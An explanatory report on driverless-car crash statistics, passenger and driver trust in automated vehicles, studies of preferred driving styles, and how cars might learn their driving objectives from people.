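These incidents come from a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers. The best independent estimate is in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. It found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024.

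| Place | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

Robotaxi and human crash counts weren't directly comparable, because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicate reports and those in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had occurred. Then they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of the crashes they kept, over about 50 million miles.

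Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. If that rate is 68% lower than the human one, human drivers would have about 4 crashes per million miles, or about 200 over the same distance. Deciding which crashes to keep is the weakest step, but the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 Waymo crashes to erase the whole difference. Chance alone could move the count of 64 up or down by about a quarter, which would put the reduction between 60% and 76%.

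Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, the densest of the four cities, was about half as large as in Phoenix or Los Angeles. IIHS doesn't explain the gap. On crowded streets, a car has more chances to hesitate or push in, but other drivers also have more chances to hit it.

Waymo's own figures are newer and somewhat better. Through the end of 2025, it claimed 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and by September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. The company has an interest in these numbers and chooses the human benchmark, but its figure for injury crashes is very close to the 81% reduction that IIHS found independently in the earlier data.

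The newer figures are also weak evidence about the effect of assertive driving, unlike the IIHS data, which end before Waymo talked about the change. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and 170 million by the end of 2025, so about 70% of the total came from 2025. If the new style had greatly increased injury crashes, the overall reduction should have shrunk, and it apparently didn't. But a small increase, or one that began only in the last months of 2025, could be too small to notice in the total.

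In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know" and criticises the boosters and journalists who treat the matter as settled. His doubt now seems too strong for ordinary crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, but it is fair for deaths. At the US average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about two deaths over the 170 million miles that Waymo had covered by the end of 2025, so one death more or less would change the comparison by half. His doubt is also fair for other companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but IIHS lacked the same figures for its rivals, so it could not calculate their crash rates.

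### How both the record and the complaints can be right

People don't notice the crashes that autonomous vehicles avoid, and most of what they complain about doesn't count towards a crash rate. Waymo's fleet was driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. At the IIHS rate, that would mean about 19 police-reportable crashes a month. Suppose that a Waymo also blocks a lane, startles a pedestrian or brakes for no reason once every 1,000 miles. That would be 15,000 incidents a month, or nearly 800 for every crash, and none of them would appear in the safety statistics.

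The two sides also use different standards, so a Waymo can easily do well in the crash statistics and still fail to satisfy the people stuck behind it. The statistics compare it with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Someone stuck behind a Waymo compares it with a competent, attentive driver, who would go around the delivery truck and stay out of the coned-off lane.

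Even a very good safety record can leave out a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, so the incidents did not raise its injury rate. California's regulator acted on them because some of the lanes had workers in them. The IIHS data come from before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so they provide very little evidence of how its cars behave on freeways.

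Cars that run the same software make the same mistakes. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually reads it correctly, but seven Waymos drove into closed lanes on a single day in May. In a larger shared failure at the start of April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

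## How does driving style build or destroy trust?

Cars in a fleet share their software, so a passenger who feels one brake unnecessarily has reason to expect the same from the others. Whether she rides again depends partly on trust, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A passenger in a driverless taxi is uncertain what the car will do at the next junction, and vulnerable because a mistake could hurt her.

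Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A driver believes that her car usually stops smoothly, comes to trust it, decides to let it handle the next junction and keeps her foot off the brake. But she may also trust the system and still drive herself because turning it on isn't worth the effort. *Trust Us* adds that people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before deciding to rely on something. Someone could trust a car equally in a car park and on a freeway, but let it drive only in the car park.

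Acceptance and perceived safety differ from trust and from each other. Acceptance is a judgement that a system is useful and pleasant to use, and perceived safety is how safe someone feels at a given moment. A passenger whose taxi waits four minutes behind a delivery truck may feel safe but not accept the service.

### Too little trust and too much

Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

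A driver who trusts driver assistance too much looks at her phone when she should be watching the road. One who trusts it too little brakes at junctions the car would have handled, which may surprise the driver behind. Distrust of driverless taxis mainly keeps people in human-driven cars, which crash more often, at least where Waymo operates. Passengers in driverless taxis have nothing to supervise, so too much trust is more dangerous for people outside the car, such as a pedestrian who steps out too close for it to stop.

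People need more than one overall level of trust in a car, because it can be good at some things and bad at others. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely someone's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" for how closely it is tied to a particular function. In the autumn of 2026, someone with well-calibrated trust would have trusted a Waymo more on an ordinary city street than beside a row of freeway cones. Software updates make trust harder to calibrate, because trust formed with one version may not suit the next.

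### How one surprise changes what people expect

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe trust as the result of a feedback loop. People start with expectations from advertising and other information, compare them with what the car does, and revise them. A simple way to write this is:

**new expectation = old expectation + k × (what happened − old expectation)**

Suppose a smooth junction counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, a passenger's expectation is 0.95, and her learning rate, k, is 0.1. One bad junction lowers her expectation to 0.855. The next smooth one raises it only to about 0.87, and she needs about ten smooth junctions to return to 0.95. Her expectation recovers slowly because she already expects smooth junctions, so each one teaches her little. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a surprise can matter so much.

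Suppose the car brakes hard on a road that looks empty. The passenger can't tell whether it detected something she missed or made a mistake, so she doesn't know when it might brake like that again. If she wrongly assumes it had a good reason, she may trust it more than she should. A supervising driver can press the accelerator or switch the system off, but a taxi passenger can't do much during the ride, though she can choose a different taxi next time.

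The driver behind an automated car has the least time to revise her expectations of it. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) cites several experiments in which people followed automated cars more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable around them, often because they assumed that such cars are predictable. At 50 km/h, a two-second gap is 28 metres and a one-second gap is 14. If the car in front brakes to a stop, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, she loses 21 metres of her gap. She stops 7 metres short if she was following two seconds behind, but hits the car if she was following one second behind.

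A merge with little room to spare can mislead people in the opposite direction. Suppose the car pulls in front of a van, and the van driver has to brake sharply to avoid a crash. The passenger may notice only that the merge worked. A supervising driver has perhaps a second to decide whether to grab the wheel. If she grabs it, she never finds out what would have happened, and if she doesn't, she may conclude that the car is good at merging and watch it less carefully next time. The van driver knows the merge worked only because she braked. Next time she may leave more room or close the gap to keep the car out.

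### Showing passengers early what the car will do

*Trust in what?* (Ekman, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) tested how driving style affects passengers' trust by taking 18 people around a Swedish test track in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself. A test driver, introduced as a technician, was secretly steering from the back seat. Each passenger experienced two driving styles, which the researchers labelled defensive and aggressive, though they intended both to seem competent. In the aggressive style, the car braked and accelerated harder and kept less distance from other road users.

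After each of seven traffic situations, the passengers rated their trust from 1 to 7. The median was 6 for the defensive style and 5 for the aggressive one. The difference was statistically significant in three situations: stopping at a red light, stopping at a barrier and passing a cyclist.

Braking for the red light may explain why gentle driving helped. The defensive style braked at up to 0.13 g and the aggressive style at up to 0.32 g. Stopping from 80 km/h with steady braking at those limits takes about 17 seconds and 194 metres in the defensive style, and 7 seconds and 79 metres in the aggressive style. A passenger in the defensive car could therefore feel it responding to the light about five seconds earlier. One passenger described seeing the lights from a distance and then feeling the car slow down.

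Gentler driving didn't always increase trust. Passengers lost trust with both styles when the car overtook another vehicle where the view ahead was blocked, because they wouldn't have overtaken there themselves. The defensive style also kept them in the oncoming lane for longer, and one passenger compared it to a grandmother's driving. At a pedestrian crossing, some passengers preferred the aggressive style because it came to a complete stop, which they saw as considerate, while the defensive style tried to keep the car rolling.

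Easy driving had little effect on trust. When the car passed an oncoming vehicle on a straight road, most passengers noticed nothing worth mentioning. Ekman and colleagues warn that such driving doesn't show people the car's limits, so they may come to trust it too much. This is a particular problem for driver assistance, because the driver supervising the system can travel a long way on easy roads before the car meets something it can't handle.

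### Four rides in a driverless pod

The best-known test with real vehicles did not find that a car should drive like a person to gain people's trust. In *Driving Style*, Oliveira and colleagues (2019) had 43 people ride alone in small driverless pods inside a warehouse laid out like a town centre. The pods had no steering wheel or pedals, only an emergency-stop button. Two pods drove at once and met at T-junctions where walls often hid one from the other.

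For 22 people, the pods drove in a human-like way. They slowed at every junction and crept forward as if to look. For the other 21, they drove as if they already knew where the other pod was. They went straight through if the way was clear and stopped if the other pod was coming, even when the passenger couldn't see it yet. Each person took four rides of about four minutes and answered 12 questions about trust after each, which gave a score between 12 and 84. Internationales Verkehrswesen's *Do passengers prefer autonomous vehicles driven like humans?* gives the averages:

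| Ride | Human-like style | Machine-like style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 | 63.2 |
| 2 | 59.6 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 69.4 |

Trust rose significantly over the four rides with both styles. The machine-like style scored higher on every ride, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.20). By the fourth ride, the difference had shrunk to 2.2 points, or less than 0.2 points per question. The result counts against the idea that human-like driving always earns more trust. But the experiment had only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size, so it doesn't prove that the two styles are equally good at building trust.

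Passengers' comments suggest that they judged the pods against different expectations. One was reassured that the pod behaved like a human driver. Another thought that a pod with sensors all round should know at once whether the junction was clear and "not need to edge out". A passenger in the machine-like pod said that going through without stopping would have felt unsafe on a real road. If people disagree about what a car can sense, the same manoeuvre can meet one person's expectations and violate another's.

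The rise in trust over four rides is easier to interpret than the comparison of styles because the same people took all four rides. But nothing went wrong on any ride, and there were no pedestrians or ordinary cars. Participants worked for a car manufacturer, and the two groups took part about a week apart. Ten participants correctly suspected that the pods were following a fixed route. They may have been learning to trust the predictability of the ride more than the car's judgement.

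### Merging with a car that seems undecided

Drivers who share the road with an automated car judge it by its movements alone. Scarì and colleagues tested this with 20 drivers, who took part in pairs in a virtual-reality driving simulator, wearing headsets. Each drove 40 motorway merges, sometimes joining from the ramp and sometimes already on the motorway. The researchers told them they would meet only each other, but in half of the merges the other car was controlled by Sadigh and colleagues' planner. This planner chooses its actions by predicting how a driver will respond, and its weights were adjusted for the simulator.

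The planner did reasonably well by the usual measures. There were 11 collisions with automated cars and three between human drivers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Merging order differed significantly only when the participant was joining from the ramp. But participants on both the ramp and the motorway spent significantly longer looking at automated cars than at human-driven ones. They also used buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, and by the end of the merge they reported feeling safe less often with automated cars.

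Thirteen of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of certain colours behaved differently from the others. One said a green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do", while another called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless". These complaints can describe the same behaviour, since a car that speeds up, slows down and then speeds up again looks undecided at first and pushy at the end.

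In response, seven of the 13 drivers became more cautious, for example by leaving more room, while five tried to get ahead. This is a problem for a planner that relies on predicting people's responses, because its hesitation makes some drivers yield and others accelerate.

The study measured perceived safety, not trust in automation, because the drivers didn't know they were meeting automated cars. The simulator had no mirrors, so people had to turn their heads to check on the other car. The questions about colour may also have prompted them to remember differences. Most participants were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. The results are good evidence that a car can merge successfully and still bother the people around it, but they apply to one planner with one set of weights.

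### When supervising drivers take over

Takeovers measure reliance more directly than questionnaires do. Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, counted takeovers by 32 drivers in a simulator. Half of the drivers were aggressive and half defensive, according to a questionnaire about their habits. Each supervised either an aggressive or a defensive car through 12 situations and could take control by pressing a button. The aggressive car averaged 52 mph where the limit was 45, and the defensive one averaged 45.

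| Driver's own style | Car's style | Trust (out of 7) | Takeovers per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Aggressive | Defensive | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Defensive | Aggressive | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Defensive | Defensive | 6.1 | 1.0 |

The groups that trusted the car most took over control least often. Whether people should get a car that matches their own driving style is a separate question, because a car that speeds also affects everyone around it.

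Trust seemed to affect takeovers through acceptance. Drivers who felt safer trusted the car more, and those who trusted it more accepted it more. Each extra point of acceptance on a nine-point scale was associated with about 21% fewer takeovers. These are correlations, so they don't establish which came first.

The timing of a takeover can also show what the driver expected. In the aggressive car, defensive drivers who took over before an intersection did so about 6.8 seconds from the stop line on average, while aggressive drivers waited until 4.4 seconds. The defensive drivers probably expected the car to have started braking by the time they took over.

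Each group had only eight drivers, so a few people had a large effect on the averages. The aggressive drivers in defensive cars took over about 22 times in all. Two of them accounted for 12 of those takeovers, all on straight roads, and one took over nine times.

Ma and Zhang programmed the car so that it would never crash if the driver left it alone, so none of the takeovers was needed to prevent a crash. The experiment can show distrust, but it can't show whether a driver who trusts the car would take over when necessary.

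### Trust after a failure

Kraus et al. studied what happens to trust when an automated car reaches its limits or fails. In their first study, 31 people played Tetris in a simulator while the car drove itself on a motorway. The car asked everyone to take over twice. For 16 of them, it also malfunctioned once, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. In the second study, the car made no takeover requests, and 23 of the 47 participants experienced the malfunction. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 throughout.

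| Event | Trust before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (31 people) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Second takeover request (31 people) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Malfunction, first study (16 people) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Malfunction, second study, unprepared (11 people) | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Malfunction, second study, prepared (12 people) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Trust fell after the malfunction but returned to its earlier level after one more successful overtaking manoeuvre. It recovered much faster than in the invented junction example, perhaps because people saw the safe stop as a sign that the car could handle its own failures. A phantom brake that nearly causes a crash doesn't reassure people in this way.

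Trust didn't recover after the second takeover request, perhaps because people forgive one request as an exception but see two as a pattern. The evidence for a lasting loss is weak, though, because participants rated their trust only once after that. That rating also came from a longer version of the questionnaire, which may explain part of the drop.

Preparation nearly eliminated the fall in trust after a malfunction. Before the drive, the prepared group had learned that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors and had practised a malfunction. People in the first study had also practised a malfunction, but weren't told why it happened, and their trust still fell. This suggests that the explanation mattered more than the practice, though the groups were small and the two studies differed in other ways.

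Trust can recover quickly after a malfunction and still be poorly calibrated. In the first study, people who had experienced the malfunction ended the main drive with an average trust of 6.0, compared with 5.7 for those who hadn't. The difference wasn't significant, but a car that fails once in a 23-mile drive is less reliable than one that doesn't, so well-calibrated trust should have been lower in the group that experienced the malfunction.

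### What simulators and questionnaires miss

A simulator gives everyone the same traffic without putting anyone in danger, but that safety also removes much of the vulnerability that makes trust matter. Many simulators don't move, so people see the car brake without feeling it. Better simulators do move, but they can cause motion sickness. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), ten of 42 participants had to stop because of it. The results therefore leave out nearly a quarter of the participants, who may be the most sensitive to how a car brakes and turns.

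*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles* points out that questionnaires are open to subjective bias and record changes over time poorly. A passenger frightened for two seconds during a merge may have calmed down by the time she rates the ride. Haselberger and colleagues add that people tend to give answers that make them look good, which may lead fast drivers to describe themselves as careful.

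Surveys of the public reach many more people, but most respondents may never have been in a driverless car. Ma and Zhang cite a 2019 American Automobile Association survey in which 71% of US drivers were afraid to ride in one. Very few of them could have ridden in one by then, so the survey measured their expectations.

Comparing riders with people who have never ridden doesn't solve this, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to try them. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 trust driverless taxis. If 20 of those 30 take a ride and five of the other 70 do, 80% of riders trust the taxis, compared with 13% of non-riders, even if riding changed nobody's mind. To find out whether riding changes people's trust, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after their first ride, including those who never ride again.

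## Do people want a car that drives as they do?

In Ma and Zhang's simulator, drivers trusted a car more when its style matched their own. This suggests that a car should copy its owner, although each driver experienced only one style and so could not choose between them. Basu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by having people ride in a car that copied their own driving, without telling them that it did.

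Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the same route in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed steering wobbles so that nobody would recognise their own drive. The students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

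Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. The styles they liked best were on average significantly more defensive than their own, but the difference was significant on only two tasks. On another task, where a slowing car forced a lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car and preferred its less cautious style. One of them said of a drive that was actually their own, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

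On each task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. A recording of someone's driving is therefore a poor guide to the style she wants from a car. The students may have liked a style because it seemed familiar, or assumed that any driving they liked must resemble theirs. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so the study can't separate these explanations.

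### Driving can feel natural and still be uncomfortable

Unlike that study, *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, by Peng, Merat and colleagues, used a simulator that moved. Twenty-four British drivers experienced three driving styles on a simulated road through countryside and villages. Two were recordings of real people, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a neural network trained on ten drivers' driving. Participants rated comfort on one day and naturalness on another, and the researchers told them that "natural" meant closest to their own driving.

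Participants found the defensive style the most comfortable. Its odds of a higher comfort rating were about four times those of the aggressive style and seven times those of the network. The 11 participants who scored highest on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and risks recognised something like their own driving in the aggressive style. They found it about as natural as the defensive style but much less comfortable.

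Nobody in this experiment rode in their own style, and each human style came from a single driver, whose quirks may have affected the ratings. The network's poor result is weak evidence about learned driving in general, because the network had very little training data and the researchers had tuned its simple controllers by hand.

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let people set an automated car's driving style themselves. Fourteen participants drove on a motorway in a moving simulator, then adjusted the automated car's speed, acceleration, overtaking, lane changes and following distance while it drove them. With their final settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had and left larger gaps. It also stayed closer to the middle of the lane, but none of the settings controlled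 lane position, so this may have come from the software rather than their preferences.

### What people say they want

These three experiments measured experienced preference, or what people liked after riding. Surveys measure stated preference, which is cheaper to collect but may change after the first ride. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people 46 questions, including how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. They used six questions of each kind to calculate a score for aggressiveness, counting a cautious answer as 0, a moderate one as 0.5 and an aggressive one as 1.

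| Group | Own driving | Wanted from the car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Women | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Craig and Nojoumian conclude that most people want a car that drives as they do, but less aggressively. The difference was modest. On average, the car people wanted differed from their own driving by about one step on one of six answers, such as driving at the speed limit instead of over it, which lowers the aggressiveness score by 0.08.

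Among people who said they trusted or somewhat trusted self-driving cars, the two scores did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that people ask for extra caution because they doubt the technology. If so, many of them may want less caution after riding in a self-driving car that drives well. But each person took the survey only once, so it can't show whether preferences change.

### Evidence in favour of matching

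Other experiments give more support to copying. In *Exploring Personalised Autonomous Vehicles to Influence User Trust*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) had 36 drivers in Ningbo, China, try a standard automated car and one that copied their own speed, acceleration and reactions. The drivers trusted the copy more, rating it 4.32 on a seven-point scale against 3.88 for the standard car. They also rated it more comfortable, but that difference was not significant.

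The standard car may have been a weak comparison. The researchers based it on interviews with ten traffic police officers and gave it a default speed of 40 km/h where the limit was 50, and some participants thought it could have gone faster. The extra trust may therefore have come from less cautious driving, whether or not it resembled the participant's own. A fairer test would have included a car that copied somebody else's driving, as Basu and colleagues' study did.

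*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) compared a copy of a person's driving style with more cautious and more aggressive versions of it. The software learned the style from how the person drove on a highway in light traffic. Twenty-four people rode in all the versions in a moving simulator. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. An average preference for caution can therefore hide a sizeable group who prefer more aggressive driving.

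Personality explained some of the split. More conscientious people tended to trust the cautious version more, and people who described themselves as fast drivers the aggressive one. The second finding conflicts with the British study, in which thrill-seekers found the aggressive style uncomfortable. The difference in roads may explain this, since speed is easier to enjoy on an open highway than on a country bend. But Schrum and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and with 24 people and many possible correlations, some will look convincing by chance.

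### On real roads

*Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) reports the best comparison using a real car. Forty-two Mercedes-Benz employees who didn't work on driver assistance first drove along a German motorway as they normally would. On the way back, they demonstrated how they would want an automated car to drive. Finally, they rode the same route in the passenger seat of a car that they were to treat as automated. Driver-assistance software did about three-quarters of the driving, and a safety driver did the rest.

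The researchers scored each drive from 0 for very defensive to 1 for very aggressive, based on top speed, following distance and time spent over the speed limit. They got three different answers to the question of what people want:

- When people demonstrated the style they wanted, it was almost the same as their normal driving, at 0.36 against 0.38. The difference wasn't significant.
- When they rated the ride, the 23 people whose style was similar to the car's found it more comfortable than the 19 who drove more aggressively than it did. The averages were 2.26 and 1.83 on a scale from −3 to 3.
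- When they chose a style from a list, 26 of the 42 included the car's, which at 0.18 was much more defensive than the average participant's.

People gave the demonstration from the driver's seat with their hands on the wheel, so they could show how they thought they wanted to be driven but couldn't feel what it was like. The comfort ratings don't establish whether people want a car that drives as they do, either. Everyone in the first group was a defensive or moderate driver, so they may have liked the ride because cautious people are easier to please with a cautious car. Nobody rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did. The statistical test also treated the ratings as independent, although each person gave about 60, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

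Trust rose slightly after the ride, from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5, and the rise didn't depend significantly on whether the car's driving style was similar to the person's own. A competent first ride may matter more for trust than perfectly matching that style.

None of these cars was driverless. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) is the best recent source on people who have paid for driverless rides. Deng and He interviewed 18 riders in Chinese cities in late 2025 and took 22 rides themselves. The riders complained that the cars were too cautious. One said that the car "doesn't dare to compete for lanes or cut in", so other drivers cut in front of it. Another said that these cut-ins made the car brake hard all the time. A third remembered the car waiting for more than 30 minutes.

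These complaints are compatible with a preference for defensive driving, because "defensive" covers at least two habits. Passengers like a car that leaves long gaps and brakes gently, but dislike one that lets everybody else go first. Most of the experiments above tested the first habit much more than the second. A score that averages following distance, speed and lane changes can't show whether someone wants a gentle car that also takes its turn promptly.

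The 18 riders were aged 19 to 29, and Deng and He recruited them largely through social media, so this sample can't show how common these complaints are. Some riders also felt safer because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law.

### Why the same person wants different things

The answer depends partly on the passenger's role. Vasile and colleagues asked people to rate how sporty their driving was, first from their own point of view and then from a passenger's. The average rose from 2.62 to 2.90 out of 5. People seem to know that the same braking feels stronger to a passenger, because a driver tenses before she brakes and her passenger notices only when the car slows. A car that copied her driving would therefore feel more aggressive to her than driving herself.

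The driving style a person wants can also depend on the trip. One of Deng and He's riders wanted a faster mode for when he was in a hurry and a smoother one for when he had elderly or pregnant passengers. Recordings of his own driving could not show the car which kind of trip he was on.

Roads and traffic also change which driving style people like. In the British study, the defensive style's advantage over the network was greater on some rural bends than on straight roads. Haselberger and colleagues varied how the car moved within its lane when oncoming traffic approached. People had trouble telling the styles apart, but their ratings of how relaxed they felt differed significantly between styles. Asking passengers which style they want may therefore miss differences that affect them.

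Knowledge of traffic rules can also affect how people judge a car's driving. On the German motorway, the test car sometimes legally overtook on the right, but most participants didn't know when this was allowed. Participants who didn't choose the car's style gave these manoeuvres an average safety rating of 0.45, compared with 2.60 among those who did. Some of the first group may have objected because they thought the manoeuvre was illegal. Explaining the rule might fix this more easily than changing the driving style.

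Experience may shift preferences in either direction. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers aged 25 to 35 liked their own style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. Haselberger and colleagues expect that preferences may change as self-driving cars become common. Preferences from a first ride could therefore be a poor basis for a permanent setting.

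Most evidence on differences between countries is about how people drive, not how they like to be driven. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024) reviews the informal cues that drivers use and finds that they vary between countries and even between regions of one country. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three countries on measures such as speed, lane changes and obedience to traffic rules. Engineers can use such data to predict what other drivers in a country will expect of a car, but not what its passengers would enjoy.

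The Chinese and German studies can't fill this gap, because they used different cars, roads and questions. One Chinese rider did attribute discomfort to local driving habits, saying that drivers in Wuhan often don't yield. The same cautious software might brake less, and so feel smoother, in a city where drivers do yield. Testing this would require passengers in several countries to experience the same situations in the same set of driving styles.

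### Whose preference counts?

A car that faithfully copies its owner's driving also copies any aggressive habits, which affect people outside the car. In the Ningbo experiment, drivers whom the researchers classed as assertive typically sped up when another car was about to overtake them, and the personalised car behaved similarly. Its owner may well have trusted it more for this, but the driver trying to overtake would have had less room to get back in.

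A rider in a hurry can also shift risk onto people who gain nothing from the trip. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a narrow stretch of 500 metres. The stretch takes two minutes at the cyclist's 15 km/h and 45 seconds at 40 km/h, so squeezing past at once saves the rider up to 75 seconds. If the driving objective counts each second saved as 1 point and the danger and fright to the cyclist as 100, the car waits. If a "hurry" setting doubles the value of the rider's time, passing gains up to 150 points and the car goes. Passing is equally dangerous under both settings, and the cyclist can't see which one the rider has chosen.

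We can't rely on riders to correct this. Deng and He cite research by Jia et al. in which users preferred robotaxis that put passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians' when the two conflicted. Their rider who wanted a faster mode also thought the car should sometimes bend traffic rules slightly, provided that passengers stayed safe, but he didn't mention anyone else's safety.

There is still a good case for letting riders choose how the car drives. They feel the jolts and know whether they are late or queasy, and the *MAVERIC* results suggest that any single style will displease many of them. In a driverless taxi, a matching style mainly affects comfort and trust. With driver assistance, it also makes mistakes easier for the supervising driver to spot, because the car normally brakes where she would. But it can make her complacent, and settings such as Tesla's speed profiles affect everyone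 around the car.

The argument for a common driving style is that other road users can learn what to expect only if cars that look the same behave the same. If one rider's setting accepts six-second gaps and another's requires eight, an oncoming driver seven seconds away can't tell whether the car will turn in front of her. In the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues, one cautious driver reported having "waited for the action of the other participant", which would leave both cars waiting if the other driver did the same.

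Riders benefit from a common style too. Several of Deng and He's interviewees liked robotaxis because the ride didn't depend on which driver turned up. The British study also somewhat supports a gentle default, since people largely agreed about the defensive style but were divided over the other two.

A common style can vary from place to place. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed that a car should take cues from the human drivers around it. If they all pull over for an ambulance, the car should too, even if it hasn't been programmed with that rule. This would help the car fit in locally, and its style would depend on local traffic instead of the passenger. But nearby drivers are sometimes all speeding, so the car also needs a way to identify habits it shouldn't copy.

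### Choice within limits

A compromise is to let riders choose among trajectories that are acceptable to everyone else. In terms of the driving objective, the car would follow this rule:

**chosen trajectory = the one that scores highest for the rider, among those with R ≤ r and E ≤ e**

As before, R is collision risk and E is the effect on others. Their limits, r and e, are the same for every rider, and a setting can change only the weights on progress and comfort. On the narrow road, a car in "hurry" mode would still stay behind the cyclist until it could pass with enough room. It could then pass promptly, accelerate harder once past her and take a faster route. To protect the cyclist, the limit e has to apply separately to the effect on each person. If E were averaged over everyone nearby, the car could frighten her and still stay within the limit by being considerate to three drivers.

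This prevents the worst trade-offs but doesn't make the car fully predictable, because its behaviour can still vary within the limits. Designers could therefore standardise, across all riders, the choices that other people have to anticipate, such as which gaps to accept and when to yield. They could let the passenger choose the route, how quickly the car accelerates on an empty road and how smoothly it takes bends.

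Even gentle braking can affect the driver behind as well as the passenger. At a red light it barely affects her, since she has to stop anyway. But if the car slows from 80 km/h almost to a stop to turn into a driveway, the gentler of the two braking strengths that Ekman and colleagues used on their test track would delay her about five seconds longer than the harder one. Harder braking would give her less time to react. A reasonable limit on braking would have to account for both the delay and her reaction time, and would depend on how closely she was following.

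## How can a car learn its objective from people?

Limits on risk and on the effect on others don't determine how a car should trade progress against comfort. Engineers often get this trade-off wrong when they choose its weights by hand, so many try to learn it from people. They can copy how people drive, work out which objective would explain that driving, or ask people which of two trajectories is better.

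### Copying recorded driving

Imitation learning, the usual way to train an end-to-end network, minimises the gap between the network's trajectories and those of recorded drivers:

**loss = average distance between the network's trajectory and the driver's**

This method doesn't require anyone to judge the driving. Problems start when the network drives, because it must make each decision from wherever its earlier decisions have put the car, while every training example began from a position that a human driver had reached.

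Yang and colleagues describe how a small error in keeping to the middle of the lane can build up until the car leaves the road. At 15 metres per second, a car pointing one degree off course drifts 26 centimetres sideways every second. A 1.8-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane therefore crosses the line in just over three seconds. A human driver would have corrected the error much sooner, so the recordings contain few examples of a car about to cross the line, and the network gets little training in steering back.

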